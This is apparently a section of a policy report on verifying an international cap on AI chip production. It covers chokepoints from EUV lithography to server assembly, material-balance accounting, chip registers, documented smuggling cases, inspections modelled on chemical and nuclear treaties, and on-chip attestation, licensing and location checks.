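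An agreement could count and limit AI chips at six steps in the supply chain. The AI shares below are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which count only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, so the true shares are somewhat higher. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) puts the number of fabs that can work at 14 nanometres or finer at fewer than two dozen worldwide. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process used for most AI chips.

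| Step | Sites | Share of output for AI | What a count gives | When a cap cuts shipments | Finding a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One maker, five main buyers | About 10% of advanced logic wafers | An upper limit, many times too high | After years | Very hard |
| Foundry | Under two dozen advanced fabs | About 10% | Working dies, if inspectors check the rejects | After 10 to 16 weeks | Hard |
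| HBM | Plants of three main firms | About 90% | Exact stacks, approximate chips | After about two months, plus stocks | Hard, but designers can use less |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's plants and a few rivals' | About 87% of CoWoS | Each finished chip | After about two months | Possible for some orders |
| Testing | At fabs and packaging plants, and at outside firms | Low for wafers, high for packaged chips | Which units work | Within weeks | Fairly easy |
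| Server assembly | Many, in Asia and North America | High on AI server lines | Chips that reach declared assemblers | Within weeks, with leaks | Easy |

### The order depends on the aim

The best place to count AI chips is at packaging, followed by HBM production. HBM records come from different companies, mostly in South Korea rather than Taiwan, so anyone falsifying both counts to match would need help in both countries. Foundries rank third. Their records reveal stockpiles of unpackaged dies and are the only ones that count chips with neither HBM nor CoWoS. Server assembly is fourth because it adds little to the count, though it begins the record of where chips go. A register of EUV machines comes last. Testing isn't ranked separately because monitors at a packaging plant could count chips at the final test, where each unit either passes or is scrapped.

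In China, monitors should start at the fabs instead, because roughly half of the Ascend chips that Huawei makes this year probably carry no HBM.

If the aim is to cut this year's output, HBM becomes the most important point to watch. It is the scarcest part, and no firm beyond the three main suppliers could fill a large order, whereas some packaging customers could switch to Amkor, ASE or Intel. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 the four American designers used 97 per cent of the world's HBM but only 84 per cent of CoWoS capacity. Stocks of memory would delay the effect only briefly. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's middle assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of that was HBM for AI chips, which would last three weeks at Nvidia's average rate of use in 2025.

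Finished chips are a bigger loophole because a cap on production would not stop their sale. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Because designers could also put less memory on each chip, the cap should apply to the total computing power that leaves the packaging plants, with HBM deliveries cut to match. Acting at the foundry would be slower, taking about 10 weeks if the foundry held back completed wafers and 16 if it stopped starting new ones.

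For a limit meant to last a decade, EUV machines are the most important point to watch, because no foundry outside China can add much advanced capacity without them. A limit on these machines would still be loose for years, since a foundry could make several times as many AI chips on the machines it already has by using capacity that now goes to phone chips. Equipment for making HBM comes second, because it is much more specific to AI. Packaging falls to last, because a company can equip a new line in under a year. China's fabs have no EUV machines to limit, so an agreement would have to restrict DUV, etching and deposition tools there instead.

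### Material balance

A plant's own count is only as honest as the plant. Inspectors can test it with a material balance:

missing = opening stock + received − closing stock − shipped − scrapped

Nuclear inspectors have long done this for uranium and plutonium. Take a packaging plant that finishes about 100,000 chips a month, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. A chip spends around eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing, so most of the plant's stock is half-finished chips on the line. For one month, the plant declares:

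| | Dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, including unfinished chips | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Received | 210,000 | 840,000 |
| Closing stock, including unfinished chips | 410,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Used during the month | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| In 97,000 shipped chips | 194,000 | 776,000 |
| In 2,000 scrapped chips | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Missing | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The missing parts are in the same ratio as in a finished chip, one die to four memory stacks, which suggests that 1,000 whole chips left without a record. If only memory stacks were missing, inspectors would look for memory that was sold separately or a miscounted delivery.

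The plant could hide the batch by declaring 3,000 scrapped chips instead of 2,000. The books would then balance, and the only trace would be a yield of 97 per cent instead of 98. Both figures are plausible, since Epoch AI models yields of 95 to 99 per cent for mature CoWoS. Overstating the closing stock by half a per cent would also hide the whole batch, and half-finished chips spread along a production line are hard to count that precisely. So inspectors have to sample the line as well as count the scrap.

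Repeated checks would make diversion easier to detect. Suppose normal variation in yield moves the number of failed chips by about 500 from month to month. A diversion of 1,000 chips in one month could then be mistaken for poor yield. Over a year, the random variation partly cancels out and comes to only about 1,700 chips (500 × √12), while diverting 1,000 chips every month adds up to 12,000.

A plant that diverted 200 chips a month would have 2,400 after a year, which is too close to the statistical noise to support an accusation. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in five days. The test also requires knowing the plant's yield without diversion. If the plant had cheated from the start, its average yield would already reflect the diversions, so inspectors would have to measure the yield themselves by retesting scrap.

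Epoch AI's estimates amount to a material balance for the whole industry, based on public figures. They leave about $2.65 billion of HBM from late 2024 unexplained, which is consistent with China's stockpiling before the export controls. So outsiders can spot a missing batch worth more than a billion dollars. But the memory in 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s costs about $3 million, far too little for this method to detect. The estimates for packaging in early 2025 are so uncertain that in many of the simulations, the four designers used more capacity than existed.

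### From the packaging plant to the data centre

Monitors also need to know where each chip goes after packaging. Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners, which an international group of governments would build by watching the fabs. Each company in the chain would pass wafers, dies and finished chips securely to the next, and if any disappeared, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the group would record its unique ID under that owner's name. Owners would then report resales and damage.

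For a B300, the record might begin at the final test, where the packaging plant reads the chip's ID. A server maker then mounts eight chips on a board and links their IDs to the server's serial number. A cloud company buys the server and installs it in a declared building, where someone reads the IDs again. Until that reading, each chip should count as in transit.

At any time, many chips would be delivered but not yet installed. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and Epoch AI notes that installation can follow weeks or months later. Designers delivered about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so if installation takes a month, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents are waiting to be installed.

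Shavit wanted the directory so that inspectors could choose chips at random and examine records of what those chips had computed. This works only if the list is complete, because inspectors can't select a chip that isn't listed. Random checks can also test whether listed chips are where their owners say. If 1 per cent were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of discovering at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). If 0.1 per cent were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

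These checks depend on IDs that are hard to fake. In written testimony to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a 2024 investigation by The Information into smugglers who were expecting an inspection. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines. To catch this, inspectors would need to read an ID burned into the chip itself. Shavit lists making that ID unalterable among the priorities for chip designers.

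Later proposals add rules for keeping the record current. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two registers, one of chip output and sales and another of who holds the chips after manufacture and what use each holder declares. Scher and colleagues would require every party to update its register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until the agency they propose certified its destruction, and owners would need permission to salvage parts. Otherwise, a state could remove working chips from the register by declaring them broken.

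Both of those schemes aim at broad membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests adding unique IDs, a registry and chain-of-custody rules to the existing export controls among American allies. It says an inspection agency would probably also start without China, and proposes that inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

### Losses after the sale

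Smugglers have diverted large numbers of chips after they left the packaging plant, so a perfect production count would have included those chips without showing that they were going to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

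The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, looks like a failed material balance. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining GPUs, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but this is unproven. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may have ties to China.

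In another case, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not store or use so many servers. A register that tracked chips until installation would have exposed this early, because the company would have had to show the servers running in a declared building.

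Known smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a middle estimate of about 530,000. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gives about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, although both methods use some of the same news reports.

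Other evidence points to large volumes. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy. A September 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia alone. That sum would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

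### Testing the idea on existing chips

Nobody keeps a global chip register today. The nearest public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Koopmanschap and Barten used it for their figure that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. For example, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 470,000 chips.

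That leaves 4.5 million without a named owner. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI treats as one group. The other 3.4 million include the holdings of CoreWeave and dozens of smaller cloud firms, companies that run their own servers, and national laboratories. Most of these owners are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further searching would leave about a million with no known owner.

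The 15.7 million figure is an estimate that Epoch AI infers from sellers' revenue, company statements and press reports, and nobody has checked it against the chips' serial numbers. The data record each chip's owner but not its user or country, so the chips that OpenAI rents count as Microsoft's or Oracle's. Analysts can name the owners of 78 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but a separate Epoch AI survey, limited to large data centres, identified buildings for only about 15 per cent.

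According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25 per cent of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and three quarters of that is in its own TPUs. These TPUs make up nearly a fifth of the world's total, and Google doesn't buy them on the open market. Outsiders have to estimate their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps Google produce them. Counting TPUs at the packaging plant would make that estimate unnecessary.

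In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an estimate that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle and under "Other", which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, to the world total. Treaty inspectors relying on that figure might have searched for chips that didn't exist, and an undercount of the same size could hide real chips from them. A register with one line per chip would prevent this kind of double counting, because the repeated ID would reveal the duplicate.

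### Chips made before the count began

Even a perfect production count tells monitors only about chips made after it starts:

chips in existence = chips at the start + chips made since − chips destroyed since

Monitors at packaging plants would count new chips, and inspectors at disposal sites would count discarded ones. Neither group would learn where an H100 from 2023 is today. Old production records at TSMC and the memory makers could help reconstruct how many chips existed when the agreement began, but they wouldn't show where those chips are now.

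Shavit warned in 2023 that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that many lacked the security features the plan required, and that governments might be unable to find them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less over time as faster ones replaced them. A production cap would slow this replacement. If 20 million H100-equivalents existed when an agreement began and it allowed 2 million more a year, the original 20 million would still be two thirds of the total after five years, assuming none wore out.

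Scher and Thiergart would begin by locating existing chips, through declarations and physical inspections, and then monitor them. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to list their chips and move them into declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. But that is also when cheating is most likely to succeed, because a state could have hidden chips before it signed, when nobody was counting them.

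Inspectors could compare a state's declaration with sellers' records of shipments there. For China, those records would leave out smuggled chips, and estimates of how many there are differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

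## How could inspectors check a chip plant without taking its secrets?

Inspectors have to see a packaging plant's scrap to check its accounts, and they need a foundry's test results to count its working dies. Chipmakers guard this kind of information closely.

A chip plant's most valuable secret is usually its process recipe, which sets the temperatures, gas mixtures, exposure doses and timings for each of the thousand or so steps that turn a wafer into chips. Rivals can buy many of the same machines, but working out the recipe takes them years. Foundries also hide their yields, the share of dies that work, because customers could use them to bargain over price and competitors could use them to learn how far behind they are. Foundries also hold the unreleased designs of customers who compete with one another, such as Nvidia and AMD.

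Governments have already agreed to let foreign inspectors into private factories that have secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers the ordinary chemical industry, because plants that make inks, plastics and pesticides could make ingredients for nerve gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

### How chemical inspections work

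The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sets out the criteria for sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The rules also cover plants that make none of these chemicals but might be able to switch to making them.

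For riskier chemicals, governments must declare plants at lower production levels, and inspectors give less notice before a visit.

| Category | Example | Declare the plant above | Inspectors may visit above | Notice | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
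| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.

The treaty requires member states to submit declarations every year, according to the text quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Under the deadlines in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year they cover begins.

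Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors tour the plant, draw up a plan, inspect the site and go through its records. They check that output fits the declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take samples on a routine visit, they typically analyse them on site, according to *The verification regime's implementation by the OPCW Technical Secretariat* (2024).

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. It has usually planned 241 a year but cut that to 200 for 2024 and 2025.

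Managed access is the part of the convention that matters most for chips. During an inspection prompted by suspicion, a site may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether listed chemicals are present, and it may ask inspectors to enter only a share of the buildings, which they choose at random. A site that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

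Any member state can demand such a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. No state has ever asked for one, even in Syria, which joined in 2013. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and it later documented chemical attacks there, some by the Syrian armed forces. The United States has weakened the procedure at home. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate made its consent to the treaty conditional on samples staying in the country.

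A chip agreement could copy the voting rule. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead let the United States and China each veto inspections of their own plants.

### The same rules in a chip plant

The schedules would work fairly well for chips. Chips with HBM could go on the strictest list and gaming cards on a looser one. Governments would also declare fabs that make only phone chips, since those fabs could switch to AI chips.

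The thresholds used in chemistry, which exempt producers too small to matter, would be harder to copy for chips. A wafer yields about 43 good H100-sized dies, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A fab would pass that level with its first good wafer, so the agreement might as well cover every fab that can make such dies.

Annual declarations would be too slow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, a fab could finish a batch of chips in January and not report it until the end of March the following year. Foundries already log each wafer at every step, so they could report monthly at little extra cost.

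Managed access would have to answer a different question in each part of the plant.

| Place | What inspectors need to know | What the plant could cover up |
|---|---|---|
| Clean room | Which lithography machines are there, and whether the rooms match the floor plan | Screens, settings, gas supplies |
| Mask store | Which sets of masks are for AI chips | The layouts themselves |
| Wafer test | How many AI dies work and how many fail | Types of defect, yields of all other products |
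| Reject store | Whether the rejects really are dead, and whether the plant destroys them | Why each die failed |
| Loading dock | How many wafers leave, and for where | Prices and contracts, other products |

At wafer test, the counts of working and failed AI dies that inspectors would use as evidence also reveal the plant's yield, which is a trade secret. Shrouding the equipment wouldn't prevent this, so the plant would have to trust the inspectorate to keep the figure confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, but a leaked yield from TSMC would be worth much more than most of what chemical inspectors learn.

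The mask store is easier to check. An inspector who looked through a set of masks would see a customer's whole design. The plant could instead run an agreed program over the layout file, on a computer that both sides had checked, and have it report only whether the design contains large blocks of matrix-multiplying circuits or connections for HBM. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes this kind of arrangement for checking private AI code and data. Nobody seems to have built one for chip layouts, and a designer could try to disguise the circuits.

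Harack and colleagues also describe cryptographic commitments, which would let a foundry keep most of its records private. The foundry would compute a short code from each wafer's record and give the codes to inspectors. A code reveals almost nothing about the record, but the two would no longer match if anyone later changed the record. Inspectors would then pick some wafers at random, and the foundry would open only those records and show the wafers.

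Suppose a foundry finishes 100,000 wafers a month and has falsified the records of 1,000. Opening 300 records gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the foundry has falsified only 25, which is one box of wafers, inspectors would have to open about 11,000 for the same chance. A foundry could therefore keep nearly all its records private under an agreement that tolerated small losses, but would have to show far more under a strict one.

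The plant would also need to hold each batch for an agreed time before shipping it, so that inspectors could check the wafers. Baker suggests a similar holding period for chips in data centres and storage sites, based on a practice of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

A chemical inspector mostly checks whether a plant is making something forbidden, while a chip inspector would have to check how much of a permitted product a plant is making. Occasional visits are less useful for checking quantities, because a plant that reports its output accurately on the day of an inspection might not do so the next week.

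Chip inspectors could visit each plant much more often than chemical inspectors do, though. Several thousand chemical plants are open to inspection, and if the number were 4,000, inspectors making 241 visits a year would reach the average plant once in 17 years. The same 241 visits spread over two dozen advanced fabs would be about ten a year at each.

Fabs are also more delicate than chemical plants. A speck of dust can ruin a die, so inspectors in the clean room would have to wear full suits and touch nothing, or watch through windows and cameras. Stopping production would be very expensive, because a fab that sells 100,000 wafers a month at an assumed $15,000 each takes in about $50 million a day.

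Sampling is the hardest part of chemical inspections to apply to chip plants. A few millilitres from a chemical tank can show whether it contains a banned substance, at no loss to the plant. A sampled die, however, contains the customer's design. Reading its circuits means stripping it layer by layer, which destroys it and reveals far more than whether it is an AI chip. An ordinary electrical test would reveal less, and would be enough to show whether a die from the reject store still works.

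### Watching the exits

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and each needed to be sure that the other's factories weren't still making them. Baker describes how the two countries monitored a total of three missile plants under that treaty and a later one. Thirty monitors lived near each plant and watched its perimeter around the clock without going inside. Fences, sensors and cameras covered the boundary, and anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the monitors measured or weighed it and X-rayed it if necessary.

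Monitoring from outside the building would suit a foundry because the monitors couldn't see its recipe. Foundry output also normally leaves as whole wafers, which are 30 centimetres across and too large to hide in a pocket. A fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month ships 4,000 boxes of 25, or about 130 a day, and a team at the gate could check them all. A low-resolution camera could measure the dies on each wafer without recording any circuits, which would be enough to distinguish a wafer with about 60 large dies from one with hundreds of phone processors. The monitors would need to open the boxes in a sealed cabinet with clean air.

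Die size alone would not identify every AI chip. AMD builds AI chips from many smaller dies, so inspectors would still need the mask records. A single missed box could also hold more than 1,000 working H100-sized dies.

The method is weaker at packaging plants and HBM makers, whose products are small enough to carry out by hand. The INF monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but monitors at a packaging plant would have to search every worker and bag. Counting units at final test, inside the plant, looks more practical.

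Staffing would be manageable. Thirty monitors at each of two dozen advanced fabs would total about 700 people, not counting monitors at packaging and memory plants.

### Floor plans, seals and cameras

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons, are a better model for counting than chemical inspections. According to Baker, states give the IAEA the designs of their nuclear plants, and inspectors compare these with the real buildings during and after construction, sometimes using equipment that detects hidden rooms. For a new fab, the visit during construction would be the least intrusive, because there is no recipe to see before the machines arrive.

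IAEA inspectors also close containers with seals that show tampering and carry an identifier, so nobody can replace a seal unnoticed. Once inspectors have counted the contents, they don't need to count them again while the seal is intact. Around 2020 they checked about 25,000 seals a year. In a chip plant, inspectors could seal stocks of finished dies, bins of rejects awaiting destruction, idle lithography machines, and wafer boxes travelling from the foundry to the packaging plant. Cameras could cover the storerooms and loading docks without filming the production line.

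Plant operators will worry that a camera sends out more than it should, and inspectors will worry that someone has tampered with it. The nuclear treaties dealt with both worries. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the host country escorted inspectors, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest, and inspectors could test the equipment against known standards.

The IAEA's annual stock-take would be harder to apply to a chip plant. At a large nuclear site, it can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days and usually involves a shutdown. At the illustrative $50 million a day, a ten-day shutdown would cost a fab $500 million in sales.

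Baker finds that the strongest system in each branch of nuclear arms control has had no known major failure. For safeguards, that means the version adopted after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1990s. The INF Treaty's record is slightly weaker, because the United States did not accuse Russia of a violation until about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Even so, the accusation probably came before the missile gave Russia much of an advantage. Russia had tested the missile outside the factories, and a chip agreement could have the same weakness. Monitors at the gates of declared fabs would not detect a packaging line in an unmarked building, so the agreement would also need challenge inspections.

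### What researchers have proposed for fabs

Baker's 2023 chip-accounting scheme is the most detailed. It backs up a register of machines with instruments, searches, floor-plan checks and gate monitors like those used under the INF Treaty, so a cheater would have to defeat several of these at once. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips worldwide would cost less than the IAEA's system or about the same, where "about the same" means less than ten times as much. But Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and says costs could otherwise be much higher.

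Wasil and colleagues start from cruder evidence, suggesting that inspectors could use a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. Inspectors could also take samples partway through production to check for any features the agreement requires. Wasil and colleagues give hiding manufacturing capacity as an example of how a state might cheat. A state could more simply move declared capacity from phone chips to AI chips, which neither floor area nor a machine count would reveal.

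*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to confirm that a fab stays under a cap or makes only authorised designs. It also notes that outsiders can confirm a complete shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. A shutdown is therefore the easiest measure to verify without learning any secrets, though the most costly for the fab's owner.

Scher and Thiergart rate inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could design and introduce it in under a year. Their version includes resident inspectors, cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

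Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful. They write that mutual verification of advanced chipmaking "may not be politically feasible". They think the leading foundries and designers stay ahead partly through trade secrets, and that the companies' governments would see exposure of those secrets as an economic and perhaps a military threat. Koopmanschap and Barten list Harack and colleagues' proposal among those with fab inspections, but Harack and colleagues leave the details of monitoring the supply chain to other researchers.

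These two judgements conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want inspections and ask whether there are technical obstacles. Harack and colleagues ask whether governments would allow inspections. On present evidence the second question is harder, and a year looks optimistic even with good will. The rules for verifying START ran to 500 pages. Work on the INF Treaty's monitoring equipment began years before the treaty was signed, and the IAEA agreed its model for inspections thirteen years after it was founded, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

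### The spying objection

Any inspector who knows enough to detect cheating at a fab also knows enough to learn trade secrets from it, even if the fab is complying. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They are not very worried about it at data centres, where an inspector using only their eyes and ears would see little beyond the rows of hardware they came to count. But an engineer walking through a rival's fab might learn a good deal just from which machines it has and where they are placed.

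Such fears have undermined inspections before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he thought foreign powers could use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. In the 1990s, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets and lobbied against a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has none. Their lobbying may not be the only reason, since the great powers also doubted that secret biological weapons threatened them much.

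The American chemical industry's main trade association, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably in part because chemical inspectors need to see less than biological ones. A chemical inspector can test for a listed molecule and ignore everything else in the plant. A biological inspector has to look at almost everything to judge what the people running a laboratory intend, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Chip inspections fall somewhere between the two, because inspectors may only need to know how many AI chips a plant makes, but an accurate count would reveal its yield.

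Baker replies that states have already accepted more sensitive disclosures. Nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This is a good argument for declarations and monitors at the gate, but a weaker one for letting inspectors into the clean room, because a stolen recipe could help a competitor catch up, whereas knowing where a missile base is doesn't help anyone build a better missile.

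Harack and colleagues also point out that inspectors can't give away what outsiders already know. Analysts and journalists regularly publish estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, yields and largest customers. Confirming those figures would do TSMC some harm, but less than revealing how it achieves its capacity and yields.

For especially sensitive data centres, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, and the same could apply to chip plants. Automated checks would reduce the risk of inspectors seeing trade secrets as they walk through the plant. But hackers could break in through any instrument connected to a production line, and the plant would have to trust the instrument's software.

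An agreement could also let states reject individual inspectors in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Taiwan could then turn away Chinese nationals, and China could turn away Americans. That would leave few qualified inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chipmaking, and many of those who know a leading fab well work for a chipmaker or one of its rivals.

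China would have its own reasons to refuse. Inspectors in an SMIC fab would see which foreign machines the company uses, how it maintains them without the makers' engineers, and how many of its dies work. The United States could use this to tighten its export controls. Even inspectors from neutral countries would be a risk, since their reports would have to reach the other parties in some form.

Baker advises beginning with a limited system and expanding it once people are used to it. The IAEA inspected only research reactors before it inspected whole nuclear industries, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Packaging plants would be a sensible place for chip inspectors to begin. Packaging is easier to copy than leading-edge fabrication, so a leak would harm TSMC less. An inspector at the final test could also count finished chips without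 seeing how the foundry made them.

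## Could verification features be built into every AI chip at the factory?

Once finished chips leave the packaging plant, counting them depends on serial numbers, which owners can fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Supermicro smuggling case, in which the men charged allegedly set out dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines already shipped to China, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

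A feature inside the chip would be harder to copy than a sticker, and monitors could check it from a distance.

### What the features would do

Recent AI chips can already prove their identity through a process called attestation. Each chip holds a secret number, its private key, and a register holds the matching public key. A monitor sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key. The monitor then uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip. The random number is new each time, so an old answer can't be reused. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then asking some of the chips to attest while switched on, which a dummy server can't do. A monitor who also times the answer can work out roughly where the chip is.

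Other features would restrict what the chip can do, for example by limiting how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. Large training runs need thousands of chips in constant contact. At the 10^15 useful operations a second that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 16 chips working alone would take about two years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Developers could still spread a run over many such groups with slower connections between them, so this feature would hinder them but not stop them.

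The strongest feature is a renewable licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie in which a chip has a computing allowance that shrinks as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until an authority signs a new licence.

Suppose each licence allowed 10^21 operations, which an H100 would use in 12 days. If a government left the agreement just after renewing the licences of 100,000 H100s, those chips could still perform 10^26 operations in total, a hundred times the MIRI limit. To keep the total under the limit, each licence would have to run out in less than three hours. The licensing service would then have to be extremely reliable, because an outage of a few hours would stop every chip that depended on it.

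### What each factory stage would add

Any new circuits have to be in the design that goes to the foundry. For counting operations, the cheapest option is to reuse counters that the H100 already has. Ansari thinks this option would be the weakest against a determined cheater, because engineers built the counters for debugging, and the chip's built-in software (firmware) can access them.

Petrie's design instead scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can switch off an essential circuit. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Their wiring would include the licensing authority's public key, so the foundry's masks would determine who could license the chip. Inspectors who reviewed masks to identify AI chips could also look for the blocks.

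The chip gets its private key later, during testing. A test machine could write the key into the chip, but the plant could then keep a copy, so it's safer for the chip to generate its own. The machine would read out only the public key, which monitors would add to the register. The number of keys added each month should then match the number of chips that passed the test. A chip that left the plant unregistered would still run unless it also needed a licence, which the authority couldn't issue without the chip's public key.

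Manufacturers could add an enclosure during packaging or server assembly, with sensors that erase the key if anyone opens it. Ansari describes another design, by Petrie and colleagues, in which the enclosure also contains a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors every instruction and piece of data going to or from the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker then has only one thing to defeat. The enclosure also has to let power and data in and let heat out, and an AI chip can give off about a kilowatt. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

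| Stage | What goes in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design sent to the foundry | Security blocks, counters, the authority's public key | Chips already made can't get them |
| Final test | The chip's private key | The plant might keep a copy |
| Packaging | Sealed enclosure, guarantee processor | Heat, and lost keys when someone repairs the chip |
| Server assembly | The same, around a whole board | Many assemblers, so many places to watch |

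### Locating a chip by timing its answer

To locate a chip, a monitor places trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known sites, and one of them sends the chip a random number to sign. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in air and about 200 in glass fibre. Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets the answer 5 milliseconds later. Because the signal has to travel there and back, the chip is within 500 kilometres if the signal went through ordinary fibre, and within 750 kilometres whatever route it took. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China.

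A slow answer proves much less, since a busy network or an indirect route also causes delay. An owner could delay answers on purpose to hide a chip's location, so monitors would have to treat persistent delays as a reason to visit.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could also use private high-speed lines to make a chip look closer than it is. This would work if the monitor converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. A monitor can avoid the error by assuming the signal moved at the full speed of light, but this gives a looser limit on the chip's distance, which is a problem near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule China out only if the chip's reply arrived in under a millisecond. The chip's computing time counts toward the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible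 distance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near countries where smuggling is likely.

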